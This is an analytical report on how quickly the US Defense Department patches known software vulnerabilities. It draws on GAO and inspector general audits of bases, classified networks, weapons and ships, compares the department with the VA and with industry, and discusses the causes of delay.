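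GAO recommended that the Deputy Secretary put a component in charge of the seven tasks. In October 2026, it still listed that recommendation as open and recorded no action on it. Officials told GAO that the department had moved on from the 2015 plan and would not set completion dates for the four tasks that missed their targets, although the chief information officer's office was still monitoring progress. Dropping an old task list is reasonable if something better replaces it, and GAO would accept other actions that serve the same purpose. But GAO also pointed out that several of the seven tasks resemble security standards the department plans to impose on its contractors.

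### Automated reporting

The department now collects much of its compliance data automatically. *DOD Endpoint Security Strategy and Evolution of Continuous Monitoring and Risk Scoring* (Hennigan and Wilson, 2025) describes DISA's system for this, Continuous Monitoring and Risk Scoring (CMRS). Network scanners and security software on individual machines record what each machine has installed and how it is set up. CMRS combines these records in near real time, and people at several levels can see which patches are missing. It also supplies the alert compliance figures for a scorecard that goes to the Secretary of Defense.

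The finance agency's main error was that its staff entered a figure of 100 percent in the central database by hand, even though its internal reports listed unpatched machines. Having the tools send their records straight to CMRS could prevent this, because staff would no longer enter the figure themselves.

Automated reporting misses machines that the tools do not cover. Components increasingly choose their own security products, and Hennigan and Wilson listed "disparate and changing tools" as an obstacle to a complete picture. Connecting a new set of tools to CMRS took two to four months of development and testing. In September 2023 the chief information officer set a minimum standard of more than 180 data items for each machine, 24 of them about vulnerability compliance, so that different products would report the same things.

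DISA planned to deploy a new version in January 2026 and start connecting it to components' networks in February. The new version was meant to give customers a credible inventory of all their devices and help them find gaps in coverage, which suggests that the old one did neither reliably. If a compliance rate leaves out machines that no tool reports on, it can rise while those machines stay unpatched.

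A different system, eMASS, tracks plans of action and officials' decisions to accept risk. An owner with an approved plan can be compliant with the alert even while CMRS correctly shows the server as vulnerable, so judging compliance requires the plan's record as well as the CMRS data.

### From inspections to readiness assessments

Cyber Command's defensive headquarters, JFHQ-DODIN, also examines units directly. When GAO reported in 2020, the headquarters was inspecting a sample of them. Some of its checks related to the seven tasks, but nobody combined the results to estimate progress across the department. According to GovCIO Media's *DOD Has a New Cyber Resiliency Assessment Program*, officials said the old program, Command Cyber Readiness Inspections, could not scale to a network the size of the department's.

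On March 1, 2024, after a nine-month pilot, JFHQ-DODIN (2024) replaced those inspections with Cyber Operational Readiness Assessments, which it described as a move from a compliance mindset to one of operational readiness. The assessors prioritize weaknesses that known attack methods depend on, such as methods for getting into a network, gaining greater privileges on a machine and moving to other machines. They pay special attention to the network boundary, including equipment that faces the internet or connects to outside systems. They also consider how well a unit carries out cyber orders, and can adjust the assessment when new orders come out. In June 2024 the headquarters' commander, Lieutenant General Robert Skinner, described the program's start as "bumpy," MeriTalk reported.

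The new approach makes sense for a unit with few administrators. A plain compliance rate gives an unpatched workstation in a locked room the same weight as an unpatched server on the internet, though the server is usually more urgent to fix. But an assessment that focuses on the most dangerous weaknesses reveals less about the rest. A base could do well because its boundary is secure and its worst flaws are fixed, even if hundreds of machines inside the network are missing months-old patches.

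## Measured patch lag across the department

A compliance rate shows how many machines met a deadline, but not how late the others were, so describing the delay takes three measures. The median patch lag is the time by which half the machines have the patch, so it describes a typical machine. The share of machines patched by the mitigation date shows how well units follow orders, and the age of the oldest flaw still unpatched shows how long the worst delays last.

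Auditors of the department mostly report the ages of old flaws that remain unpatched. To calculate the median patch lag, they would need the date each patch was installed on every machine, including machines patched long before the audit. It is much easier to visit a base with a list of flaws found years ago and check which ones are still there.

### How averages and audits mislead

Suppose an office checks its ten servers 100 days after a patch comes out. Administrators installed the patch on seven of them after 2, 4, 5, 7, 9, 12 and 20 days, and the other three still lack it. The average lag for the seven patched servers is 8.4 days. Including the other three at 100 days each raises the average to 35.9 days, which is still too low because their lag is still growing.

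The median changes much less, from 7 days for the seven patched servers to 10.5 days for all ten. It works well with incomplete patching as long as more than half the machines have the patch, but it gives no information about the three unpatched servers. Statisticians therefore prefer a survival curve, which shows the share of machines still unpatched over time. In this example the curve falls to 50 percent on day 9 and stays at 30 percent from day 20 onward. Drawing the curve requires repeated scans or a full set of installation dates, but an auditor often visits only once.

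A single visit has the opposite bias, because administrators have already fixed most of the easy flaws by the time the auditors arrive. A base might have ten new flaws every 30 days that each take 3 days to fix, and one that takes 300 days. On an average day, auditors would find one of the quick repairs and ten of the slow ones unfinished, even though administrators fix 10 of every 11 flaws within 3 days. Finding very old flaws at a base therefore doesn't show that its typical repair is slow.

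### The 2026 summary and the annual security review

The 12 reports behind DoW OIG's June 2026 summary contained 41 recommendations on managing vulnerabilities and patches. The inspector general had closed 35, and 6 were still open. One report made no recommendations because it described components' good practice of scanning some products for flaws before buying or using them.

The other reports describe similar failures. Components scanned their networks inconsistently, left known flaws in place and installed updates late. Contractors that held military information also failed to find and fix flaws in time, although their contracts required it. Their administrators wrote no plans of action for the flaws they could not fix.

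Closing 35 of 41 recommendations is progress, but it doesn't measure patching. Many of the recommendations are for new procedures, such as having contracting officers check that contractors fix their flaws. DoD OIG closes a recommendation after verifying that officials took the agreed action, which may or may not speed up patching. In August 2020, DoD OIG counted 459 open recommendations on all aspects of cybersecurity, some of them open since 2011.

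The summary also cites the inspector general's annual review of the department's information security, which federal law requires. The review covers how far components use vulnerability scanning and patch management. The summary repeats an April 2025 finding on this, but the public version blacks out the numbers and most of the key words. The remaining text indicates that systems outside the national security category lacked something, and that intruders could use those systems to reach more sensitive ones.

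DoD OIG's *The DoD’s FY 2024 Compliance with the Federal Information Security Modernization Act* (2025) bases that finding on data from eMASS, the system that also tracks plans of action, where components record which security controls each of their systems has. The inspector general considered a control generally in place if components reported having it on at least 75 percent of the systems reviewed, so a control could pass while a quarter of the systems lacked it. Components fell short on controls in 9 of the 37 areas reviewed, including two in configuration management, the part of the review that covers patching.

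This method depends on accurate entries, and some were wrong. Several components had listed systems as having a continuous authorization, a newer kind of approval that relies on constant monitoring, although the department had not approved any system for one. Even a correct entry shows only that a control exists, not how many days a patch takes.

### Old flaws at Navy and Air Force bases

The longest delays on the public record come from two audits of critical infrastructure. In December 2016, Congress ordered the department to look for cyber vulnerabilities in the infrastructure its most important missions depend on. The Joint Staff listed 64 priority installations (24 Army, 12 Navy and 28 Air Force). Assessors examined control systems there, the computers that run services such as electricity, water and heating. The inspector general later checked how the Navy and Air Force had responded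 to the results, and the Army's own audit agency checked the Army's response.

The Navy assessed 14 installations between July 2020 and November 2023. Eight were among the 12 on the Joint Staff's list, and six were not. Pandemic travel limits kept assessors from the other four on the list. For DoD OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Defense Critical Infrastructure* (2025), auditors asked about the status of serious flaws found in the 14 assessments. The auditors visited two installations, toured two more virtually, and reviewed evidence such as network diagrams, screenshots and funding requests.

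The Navy had completed 11 of the 14 assessments by the end of 2022, but by November 2024 it had made "minimal progress" in fixing the flaws they found. The counts are blacked out. Officials said they had fixed some flaws but had no documents to prove it, and they did not know the status of others. A Navy official told the auditors that the service believed it had to identify the flaws but not fix them.

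The audit therefore measured what the Navy could prove. The Navy may have fixed more flaws than that, because many people who had worked on the assessments had changed jobs without handing over their records. But it could not show its own leaders that the flaws were gone either, and nobody had been tracking all of them. In March 2024, during the audit, the Navy began adding the assessment results to a tracking system.

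The Air Force's flaws were older. A National Security Agency team assessed 29 installations for the Air Force between July 2019 and September 2021. For DoW OIG's *Audit of Cyber Vulnerabilities Impacting Department of the Air Force* (2026), auditors chose five installations with serious flaws, considering their risk scores, distance from one another and reported progress. At each one, they drew a statistical sample of the flaws the Air Force had listed as fixed or in progress, and a nonrandom sample of those listed as "not started" or "other."

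The auditors found that the Air Force had fixed some of the sampled flaws, partly fixed others, made plans for a third group and done nothing about the rest. The numbers in each group are blacked out, but the dates are public. By December 2025, any flaw still unfixed was between 4.2 and 6.4 years old, counting from the assessment that found it. If the flaw was a missing patch that had come out before the assessment, the patch lag was even longer.

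These audits also included flaws other than missing patches. One Air Force example concerned diagrams of how data moves through a network, and the Navy's assessments included weaknesses in physical access to equipment. In another Air Force case, auditors saw a computer still running outdated software. They counted the fix as planned rather than neglected because officials produced a contract that covered the update.

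At one base, the official in charge of system security had reported more fixes than the auditors could confirm. The auditors questioned whether the official's other reported fixes were real and recommended that the base check all of them. The unconfirmed reports resemble the finance agency's false reports of full compliance in 2011, although the Air Force audit covered a different kind of equipment.

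The label "other" covered flaws that nobody was following up on. The Air Force's civil engineers used it for systems that belonged to someone else, such as the base security forces or the Defense Logistics Agency. They assumed the assessors had reviewed those systems by mistake, and began notifying most of the owners only after the auditors raised the issue. Some owners may therefore have spent years unaware of flaws the Air Force knew about.

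The summary's count of six open recommendations is also hard to explain given these two audits. In May 2026 all three of the Air Force audit's recommendations were open, with completion dates from September to December. An undated DoD OIG online listing shows the Navy audit's four as open too, and another DoD OIG listing includes an open recommendation about unfixed flaws at US Southern Command. That makes at least eight. The listings may be out of date, or the summary may have counted differently.

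### Shared security equipment and mobile apps

DISA distributes patches to the rest of the department, but auditors have also found serious flaws on equipment that DISA managed itself. The Joint Regional Security Stacks are sets of firewalls, routers and other devices that inspect traffic entering and leaving military bases. The department planned to replace more than 1,000 local sets with 48 regional ones, including 23 on the unclassified network. DISA had deployed 13 of those 23 by March 2019.

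DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD’s Implementation of the Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) found that DISA had not fixed critical- and high-severity vulnerabilities on the stacks. The program office had a plan for managing vulnerabilities but did not make sure DISA staff followed it. Nextgov's *Audit Raises Concerns for Pentagon’s Joint Regional Security Stacks* (2019) described the critical flaws as "numerous."

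Replacing 1,000 sets of equipment with 48 should make patching easier, since there are fewer devices to update. It also makes late patching more dangerous, because one unpatched stack may expose every base whose traffic passes through it.

A February 2023 advisory on mobile apps provides one of the few exact dates. DISA was offering messaging and social media apps with known flaws for use on government phones, including a flaw that let attackers run their own code in Android apps. The National Institute of Standards and Technology had published that flaw in August 2020, according to DoW OIG. It had therefore been public for up to 30 months when the auditors found it, and probably somewhat less, because they must have found it before the advisory came out. This figure measures the time since the flaw became public, not since a patch was released.

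### Remote access during the pandemic

DoD OIG's *Audit of Maintaining Cybersecurity in the Coronavirus Disease–2019 Telework Environment* (2021) came close to measuring patch lag directly, but the public version omits the results. The audit covered one organization each in the Army, Navy and Air Force, along with the Defense Logistics Agency. Auditors compared successive scans of the virtual private networks (VPNs) that let people work from home, drew a sample of the flaws and calculated how long each had taken to fix.

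The auditors concluded that the Army and the Air Force had not fixed known VPN flaws in time. An Army scan in October 2020 found unfixed flaws, and none of those the auditors sampled was on a plan of action. Army administrators told the auditors they would rather spend their time fixing flaws than writing plans. That is reasonable for an overworked team, but without plans, there was no record of when the remaining repairs were due or what protected the machines in the meantime.

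A cyber readiness inspection found VPN flaws at an Air Force network squadron in August 2020. By December, the Air Force had not produced scans or plans showing that it had dealt with them on the schedule it had set. Much of the workforce depended on VPNs during those four months.

Two years later, DoD OIG's *Audit of DoD Actions Taken to Implement Cybersecurity Protections* (2023) again examined remote access. It recommended that the Joint Service Provider, part of DISA, set time limits for fixing all vulnerabilities and write plans for any it could not fix in time. The recommendation implies that some flaws had no time limit, and without a deadline, a unit cannot calculate the share of flaws it fixed on time. The inspector general has since closed this recommendation.

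### Flaws that red teams found

The department's red teams have often shown that an attacker can use the flaws they report after a test attack, so these flaws are a good check on whether components fix the most urgent problems. In March 2020 the inspector general published a follow-up audit of how components had responded to red-team findings.

DoD OIG recommended that US Southern Command, which covers Central and South America and the Caribbean, rank the unfixed flaws that red teams had found, fix the high-risk ones immediately, and put any others on an approved plan of action. Alerts already require such plans, but a red team can find weaknesses that no alert covers.

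The same listing shows three other recommendations as open. Under them, the department would work out how many red teams it needs and what training and tools those teams should have. If there are too few teams, some networks will not get a red-team test, and the auditors' lists will leave out any flaws that only an attacker would notice.

### Whether the military is unusually slow

Civilian agencies also leave serious flaws open for long periods. The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) is the best comparison because its figures are public. The research organization MITRE tested five of the VA's most important systems and reported 442 findings between September 2023 and February 2024. The findings included missing patches, bad settings and weak access controls, and MITRE rated 29 of them high risk.

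According to GAO's *Independent Assessment and VA Response Generally Met Requirements* (2025), the VA reported that it had fixed 215 of the 442 findings by October 2024 and 379 by July 2025, including 27 of the 29 high-risk ones. The other two had been open for 17 to 21 months, although VA policy allows 60 days. Another 20 findings, all moderate-risk, were more than a year past their 90-day limit.

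Progress also varied within the VA. It had fixed every finding on one system but only 51 percent of those on another, where it expected to finish in January 2028.

The VA's oldest flaws seem young compared with the Air Force's, partly because GAO checked sooner. In July 2025, the findings from MITRE's tests were at most about two years old. The table shows the possible ages, calculated from the dates in the three audits.

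| | Assessors reported the flaws | Auditors' latest date | Possible age of an unfixed flaw | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Sept. 2023 to Feb. 2024 | July 2025 | 1.4 to 1.8 years | 86 percent reported fixed |
| Navy | July 2020 to Nov. 2023 | Nov. 2024 | 1 to 4.3 years | "Minimal progress" |
| Air Force | July 2019 to Sept. 2021 | Dec. 2025 | 4.2 to 6.4 years | Some fixed, some untouched |

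Most of the Navy's flaws had been known for longer than the VA's, and the Navy could show far less progress in fixing them, but the comparison isn't entirely fair. GAO relied on the VA's own reports of what it had fixed, whereas the Navy's auditors asked for proof. The VA also had to send Congress a repair plan, which it expected to cost $60.8 million, while the Navy thought it did not have to make repairs. The Navy's building control systems may also be harder to update than the VA's systems.

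*Audit finds Interior computers vulnerable to hacking* (Doyle, 2025) reports a similar problem at another civilian agency, the Interior Department, where the inspector general found a "high number" of unresolved critical and high-impact vulnerabilities.

In industry, the newest large study is Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches. The security company Qualys contributed more than a billion anonymized records on flaws in CISA's catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities. Each case is one flaw on one machine. *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, written for Qualys (Abbasi 2026), reports that 35 percent of cases in 2025 were still open 28 days after CISA added the flaw to its catalog, up from 27 percent in 2024. About 9 percent, or 47 million cases, showed no sign of being fixed.

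The median time from detecting a flaw to closing it was only 9 days. Both figures can be correct, because companies may fix half their cases quickly and leave a large minority open for months. A company that reported only its median would appear to patch with little trouble.

Abbasi attributed the worse result in 2025 to volume. Cases rose from 296 million to 527 million in a year, and companies closed more of them than ever but could not keep up. Qualys promotes automated repair, so it has an interest in concluding that manual patching has reached its limit, but the rise in unpatched cases is informative whatever the best remedy is.

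Verizon studied more than 13,000 organizations and found that they had fully fixed only 26 percent of the cataloged flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent a year earlier, CyberScoop reported. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. This is much longer than Qualys's 9 days, probably because "fully" means on every affected machine in an organization, while Qualys counted each machine separately.

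A long tail of unpatched machines is therefore common outside the military. The public evidence doesn't show whether the department typically patches more slowly or more quickly than industry, because the industry figures track many repairs over time, while most of the military figures describe old flaws at particular sites.

### From a few sites to the whole department

The audits found serious unfixed flaws in the Army, Navy, Air Force, DISA and a combatant command over about seven years. Even a few sites are enough to show that late repairs are not limited to one service or one commander.

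The inspector general deliberately chose five Air Force bases with serious flaws, so its results can't be used to estimate how many of the 28 bases it could have chosen had left flaws unaddressed. (The Air Force had assessed 29, but the inspector general left out one that the department treats as an Army installation.) Officials at all five said they had taken no action on some flaws. If the five had been a random sample, the inspector general could have concluded with 95 percent confidence that at least 17 of the 28 bases had neglected some flaws. If only 16 had, a random draw would have picked five of those bases less than 5 percent of the time.

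The statistical samples within each base can indicate how many of the flaws that the base reported as fixed or in progress really were, but the results do not generalize to other bases or to the flaws listed as "other."

The audits also don't show whether patching has improved. The 2019 audit covered network security equipment, the 2021 audit covered VPNs, and the two most recent infrastructure audits covered control systems at bases, so differences in their findings could reflect the type of equipment rather than a change over time.

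Audits of old flaws also tend to miss cases where units respond well. After the Ivanti flaws of early 2024, DoD OIG reviewed five of the department's 45 network areas and found that they had generally followed the emergency orders, although one organization kept using the vulnerable devices.

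## Measured patch lag on classified and disconnected systems

Classified systems are harder to patch than the department's office computers, and administrators may feel less urgency when outsiders cannot reach the machines. However, an intruder could do more damage on classified systems, which is a reason to patch them faster.

Since 2018 the inspector general has audited several classified systems and found known flaws unfixed on some of them. The public versions of these audits omit nearly all the counts. They show that long delays happen on classified networks, but not whether the typical delay is longer or shorter than on ordinary ones.

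### Missile-defense networks

The most detailed evidence comes from the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Security Controls at DoD Facilities for Protecting Ballistic Missile Defense System* (2018). Congress ordered the audit after the director of the Missile Defense Agency told a House subcommittee about threats to systems that hold technical information about missile defense, such as engineering drawings, algorithms and source code. An enemy might use this information to get missiles past US defenses. The auditors examined only classified networks, because the department did not keep the information on unclassified ones.

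The auditors visited 5 of the 104 locations that managed the information. They didn't choose the five at random, and the public version doesn't explain why they picked them, so the results can't be projected to the other 99. Even a random sample of five would be too small for a precise estimate, because problems at three of them would be consistent with problems at anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent of all locations.

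At each location, the auditors compared two scans of the same network from the first half of 2018. A flaw that appeared in both had gone unfixed for at least the time between them, which was 53 days at one location (January 13 to March 7). This method is better than a single visit because it gives a minimum delay for each flaw without relying on administrators' reports.

At three of the five locations, administrators had not consistently fixed known flaws, including some rated critical or high. They had listed some of the remaining flaws in plans of action, but not others. The audit's cover gives June 28, 2043, as its declassification date. The public version omits the number of flaws at every location but includes four dates.

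| Starting date | Auditors' check | Time elapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw first identified in 1990 | April 2018 | 27 to 28 years |
| Flaw first identified in 2013 | April 2018 | 4 to 5 years |
| Flaw first identified in 2016 | April 2018 | 1 to 2 years |
| Alert's mitigation date, June 6, 2017 | July 2018 | About 13 months |

The first three rows probably overstate how long administrators had neglected the flaws. "Initially identified" seems to mean the year the flaw became known to security specialists, not the year the location found it. A network built in 2010 could have a flaw from 1990 if someone installed old software on it. A flaw that old might also be an unsafe setting rather than a missing patch, and the redactions make it impossible to tell. Still, the auditors described the 1990 flaw as critical, and it was still present three months after the location's own scan detected it in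 January 2018.

The last row is the best evidence of lateness because it tracks compliance with an order. More than a year after the mitigation date, one location had neither fixed the flaw nor included it in a plan to fix it, so it had not complied even by the most lenient standard.

One organization's deputy chief information officer told the auditors that it required administrators to deal with critical flaws within 7 days and high-severity flaws within 30. Under those deadlines, any critical or high-severity flaw that appeared in both scans, taken 53 days apart, was late. The organization's name is redacted, so it is unclear whether it ran one of the three locations with overdue flaws. The federal security standard that the department follows lets each organization set its own deadlines.

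The other two locations did better. One had fixed everything except items rated "informational," which have no significant effect on a network. The other still had medium- and low-severity flaws but planned to fix them by July 30, 2019. The auditors accepted the plan, although it allowed the flaws to remain for another 13 months. These two locations show that administrators can keep up with serious flaws on a classified network, so classification alone doesn't explain the failures at the other three.

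It is less clear why these flaws went unfixed. Officials at the three locations could not say why they had left flaws off their plans. One location had accepted the risk of some flaws but had no documents to justify the decision. Administrators would normally use a plan to record obstacles, such as a patch that breaks a test program. Without that record, nobody can tell whether a flaw was hard to fix or had been forgotten. The auditors attributed their findings as a whole to officials who did not consistently check that their security measures worked or consider what would happen if those measures were missing.

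Officials explained some of the other weaknesses, saying, for example, that old systems lacked the capacity to encrypt data or that there was no money for the software. They offered no such explanation for the missing plans.

The organizations responsible did not comment on the draft report. One recommendation was that they develop a plan to deal with vulnerabilities on time at all facilities that manage missile-defense information. In May 2024, more than five years later, the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed it as open in at least two entries, possibly for different organizations. An open recommendation doesn't prove that the 2018 flaws remained. The inspector general's June 2026 summary does not cover this audit, so its count of open recommendations excludes this one.

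In March 2018, the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Logical and Physical Access Controls at Missile Defense Agency Contractor Locations* reported that contractors holding the same kind of information had also failed to fix known flaws in time. The audit covered both classified and unclassified systems, but its findings don't show which were worse.

### A command system that nobody thought was theirs to patch

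The Global Command and Control System–Joint gives the president, the Secretary of Defense and military commanders a shared picture of operations on land, at sea, in the air, in space and in cyberspace. It handles drone video and targeting data. If importance guaranteed good maintenance, it would be one of the Defense Department's best-maintained systems.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Security Controls Over the Department of Defense's Global Command* (2020) examined seven sites that the department considered critical to the system. Auditors checked 17 security controls and found that officials had not consistently implemented eight of them, including vulnerability management. The public summary doesn't give the number or age of the unpatched flaws.

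The reason it gives is that cybersecurity officials at all seven sites thought DISA was responsible for the system's security controls. In fact, each site had to implement the controls, and its commander had to appoint people to do so. The commanders had not made these appointments, and the Joint Staff had not enforced the policy.

The way the department approved the system may have contributed to the confusion. The system had a "type authorization," a single approval that lets many sites install the same system if each site puts the required controls in place. Each organization was supposed to run certain controls for all its systems, including vulnerability management. A site could easily have assumed that a centrally approved system was also centrally maintained, although the auditors did not draw this connection.

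At least two sites agreed to improve their vulnerability management. Two other commanders did not respond to the recommendations before the inspector general published the report. Another site was no longer operating the system.

### Findings withheld from the public

Two other audits of classified technology contained findings on vulnerabilities or patches, but their public versions don't include them.

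The first concerned SIPRNet, the department's Secret network. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Followup Audit on the Military Departments' Security Safeguards Over SIPRNET Access Points* (2019) reviewed six Army, Navy and Air Force bases and found that officials had not corrected problems the office had reported earlier. The published findings concern incomplete access forms and missing security training. Nextgov's *Problems with Pentagon's Classified Data Access Could Put Lives at Risk* (2019) reports that the inspector general withheld two more findings, one classified as secret and the other marked for official use only.

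DoW OIG later included this audit in its 2026 list of 12 reports with findings on vulnerability or patch management. None of the audit's published findings covers either topic, so at least one of the withheld findings probably does. The public record therefore indicates that auditors found a problem with how these bases handled vulnerabilities on SIPRNet, but not what the problem was or how long it had lasted.

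The second audit, from December 2024, is also on the 2026 list. It covered phones and other mobile devices that carry classified information. The DoD Office of Inspector General redacted four of the eight parts of one department-wide recommendation. The other four deal with inventories, training, user agreements and incident response plans, so any recommendation on patching is presumably in the redacted parts.

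The inventory finding still matters for patching, because an administrator who has no record of a phone can't confirm that it has the latest update. The auditors recommended that a DISA directorate update its records for all its classified mobile devices to include six required pieces of information. In June 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed that recommendation as open.

These omissions are common. The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Summary of Reports and Testimonies Regarding Department of Defense Cybersecurity* for the year to June 2019 covered 46 reports, 13 of which were classified. A Freedom of Information Act request can produce a censored copy, but it may take years. The office received a journalist's request for its report *Navy Commands Need to Improve Logical and Physical Controls Protecting SIPRNET* in December 2014 and answered it in September 2018.

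Secrecy may protect machines that are still unpatched, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the department maintains its classified systems better than the rest. The published numbers contain more evidence of late patching on unclassified systems, partly because the department publishes more about them.

### Weapon systems

Computers in weapons are often harder to update than office machines because a faulty patch could disable the weapon. The main public record comes from the Pentagon's test office, the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), which tests new systems under realistic conditions and reports to Congress each year.

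Its older reports describe recurring security flaws. In fiscal year 2013 the office found about 400 vulnerabilities in 33 systems, according to Defense Daily's *DOT&E Finds More Than 400 Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities*. Developers could have found about 90 percent of them in earlier tests. The next year's report covered more than 40 systems, and common problems included out-of-date or badly installed software, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. The report for fiscal year 2017 said network defenses had improved somewhat but flaws in software patching persisted, according to Defense Daily.

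None of these findings measures patch lag. The test office counted the flaws it found during a test but did not report how long a patch had been available or how long the repair took afterward. The systems also changed from year to year, so the counts can't show whether patching improved.

The findings suggest that some of the delay starts before a weapon enters service. A developer may choose an operating system early in a project and build everything else around it. If nobody updates it during the years of development, the weapon reaches its first unit with a backlog of missing patches. Measuring patch lag from the day of delivery would miss that part of the delay.

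The introduction to DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) calls on testers to work with program managers from the start and find cyber vulnerabilities while they are cheaper and easier to deal with. This is much the same advice that followed from the 2013 results, which suggests that many programs still find their flaws late.

### Ships

Ships are particularly hard to patch because they spend months at sea, share limited satellite links among many users, and run systems that the crew may not be able to switch off. In fiscal year 2013, the test office found serious vulnerabilities in the Navy's shipboard network, among other systems, according to Defense Daily.

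Major updates can move slowly. Planning the tests for one series of updates to Aegis, the combat system on many Navy warships, has taken more than two years. The Navy delivers these updates in "baselines," each of which combines new hardware and software and builds on the one before. DOT&E, the Pentagon's test office, approved a test plan for one version, Baseline 9.2, in July 2023 and a master plan for testing the wider Baseline 9 series in September 2024. It reported that the Navy expected to submit a revised master plan and another test plan during fiscal year 2026.

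But a baseline mainly adds capabilities, such as support for a new radar. The Navy may be able to install an urgent security patch faster, between baselines. The Aegis dates show how long a patch might wait if it had to be part of a larger upgrade, not the ship's normal patch lag.

Bandwidth and time in port could each limit how fast a ship's systems are patched. Suppose, as an invented example, that a ship can spare 256 kilobits per second of its satellite link for updates. A 2-gigabyte update contains 16 billion bits, so it would take a little over 17 hours to arrive if the connection never dropped. Ten such updates would take about a week. That wouldn't explain a delay of several months, and a supply ship could bring the same files on a disc.

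Waiting to reach port can cause a much longer delay. If the crew can restart the combat system only in port and the ship is away for 210 days, a patch that comes out on day 30 has to wait 180 days. If patches come out evenly over the voyage, the average wait is 105 days, even if the Navy tests every patch and sends it to the ship immediately. More bandwidth would not shorten this wait. The Navy would need a way to update the system while it was running, or a second copy that could take over during the restart.

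Being out of contact also delays verification. A crew might install a patch at sea weeks before the ship can send a new scan to shore, and until then the department's central records would still list the flaw. The records could also omit a flaw that the ship does have, if its last scan took place before anyone knew of the flaw.

### The argument that isolation makes delay tolerable

The usual defense of late patching on these systems, and a serious one, is that attackers cannot exploit a flaw on a machine they cannot reach. Patching also has risks, because every update could break something and every disc carried into an isolated network could introduce malicious software.

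The argument can be written as a simple product:

expected loss = chance of reaching the machine × chance that the attack then works × damage

Isolating a computer lowers the chance that attackers reach it, and patching lowers the chance that they break in once they do. Suppose attackers have a 40 percent chance of reaching an office computer in a given year, but only a 5 percent chance of then breaking in because it is fully patched. Their chance of success is 2 percent. If they have a 2 percent chance of reaching an isolated computer and a 90 percent chance of then breaking in because it lacks patches, their chance of success is 1.8 percent. In this example, the isolated computer is slightly safer even without the patches.

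The argument weakens if either of two assumptions in this invented example changes. If a break-in on the isolated computer would do ten times as much damage as one on the office computer, the isolated computer's expected loss is nine times as high. And if attackers have a 10 percent chance of reaching the isolated computer, rather than 2 percent, the chance of a successful attack on it rises to 9 percent. The conclusion depends on an estimate of how well the isolation works, which is hard to check.

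A low estimate requires assuming that nobody with legitimate access is disloyal or careless, that no disc or drive brings in malicious software, and that no route leads in from a less secure network. The missile-defense auditors found reasons to doubt the first two assumptions.

Isolating a network offers no protection against insiders, who already have access. The auditors sampled 188 of the 9,059 users on the networks they tested. For 82 of the 188, the auditors could not determine whether the person's duties justified access, because administrators had no adequate written record. Most or all of the 82 may well have needed access, but without adequate records, the organization has little basis for assuming that none of them is a threat. Unpatched flaws make an insider more dangerous, because some let an ordinary user take control of a server.

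Physical barriers were not reliable either. Security footage at one facility showed a visitor getting in without authorization by pulling open a door whose sensor had been faulty for about four years. She stopped to ask for directions, and neither the person she spoke to nor the security officer at the front desk asked to see her badge.

The evidence on removable media is less direct, because it mainly concerns secrets getting out. At some locations, officials had no way to monitor how much data people copied from classified networks onto discs and drives. One security manager said that less than 1 percent of the controlled unclassified information on such media was encrypted, though encrypting a drive would not stop it from carrying malicious software in. A location that doesn't keep track of its removable media also can't be confident about what people bring in on them. It can't simply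 ban them, because an isolated network may need them to receive patches and data. In May 2024 the DoD Office of Inspector General still listed as open a recommendation to protect and monitor removable media.

Whether the third assumption holds depends on the network. DoW OIG's warning that intruders could move from ordinary systems into more sensitive ones is a good objection for a classified network that exchanges data with other networks, but a much weaker one for a laboratory enclave with no outside connections, where the main concerns are insiders and infected discs.

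The public version of the missile-defense audit describes no break-in through an unpatched flaw, but this is limited evidence that isolation protects unpatched systems, because one location might not have noticed a break-in. It had no system for detecting intruders on its classified network because its security device lacked the capacity. Officials asked for money to replace the device in December 2017 and were still waiting for approval in September 2018. The DoD Office of Inspector General listed its recommendation on intrusion detection as open in May 2024.

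Isolation can still justify a longer deadline for less serious flaws, as it does in CISA's rules for civilian agencies. The missile-defense location with a dated plan for its medium and low flaws made a similar distinction. The location that ignored a Cyber Command alert for 13 months was not putting off a less serious fix, because those alerts cover only the most urgent flaws.

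## Why patches arrive late, and when they have arrived fast

Before a military machine gets a patch, someone has to learn of the flaw, order a repair, find the affected machines, obtain and test the patch, and approve the change. Someone then has to install the patch and check that it worked. DoW OIG's June 2026 summary lists missed testing, deferred approvals and uneven deployment as lapses that can create a backlog of patches, but it does not estimate how many days each one adds.

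### Seven steps and what slows them

The table gives one documented cause of delay for each step. The last column shows whether that delay would grow with the number of machines, the number of separate approvals, or neither. This column is inferred from how each step works, not taken from auditors' findings.

| Step | A documented cause of delay | The delay grows with |
|---|---|---|
| Learning of the flaw | Air Force engineers told most owners of some flawed systems only after auditors raised the issue | Neither |
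| Issuing an order | The manual for alerts lacked requirements for flaws that red teams found | Neither |
| Finding the machines | The finance agency could not support its count of affected machines for 28 of 52 alerts | Machines |
| Obtaining and testing the patch | Microsoft held back updates for Dell computers after customers had problems with them | Neither (it grows with the number of different setups) |
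| Approving the change or a plan | An official approved one plan of action 25 days late | Approvals |
| Installing the patch | Aging equipment could not support every task in a 2015 order | Machines |
| Verifying the repair | Navy staff changed jobs without handing over their records | Neither |

Testing takes longer when machines differ from one another. An administrator with 5,000 identical laptops can test a patch on a few of them, but 50 servers that each run different software may need 50 tests. In the Dell case, from July 2026, a patch worked on most computers but failed on one maker's. Microsoft stopped updating those machines until it understood the problem, The Stack reported, so the delay was not their owners' fault.

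Some old systems have no patch to test, because a company normally stops writing patches for a product when it stops supporting it. The only complete repair is then to replace the system, which takes money that local administrators don't control. Raw Story's *Top cyber general warns of Pentagon 'peril' as tech vulnerability spikes* (2026), which relays a Washington Post article, describes systems that had gone nearly 30 years without major upgrades. It reports that Lieutenant General Stanton of DISA blamed a habit of funding advanced weapons ahead of network maintenance. It also cites a 2025 GAO review of 24 Pentagon technology programs, two of which had no strategy for cybersecurity risk.

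A shortage of staff makes every other cause of delay worse, because fewer people have to test and install the same patches. The Army administrators who skipped their plans of action to spend more time on repairs might have had time for both if their team had been larger.

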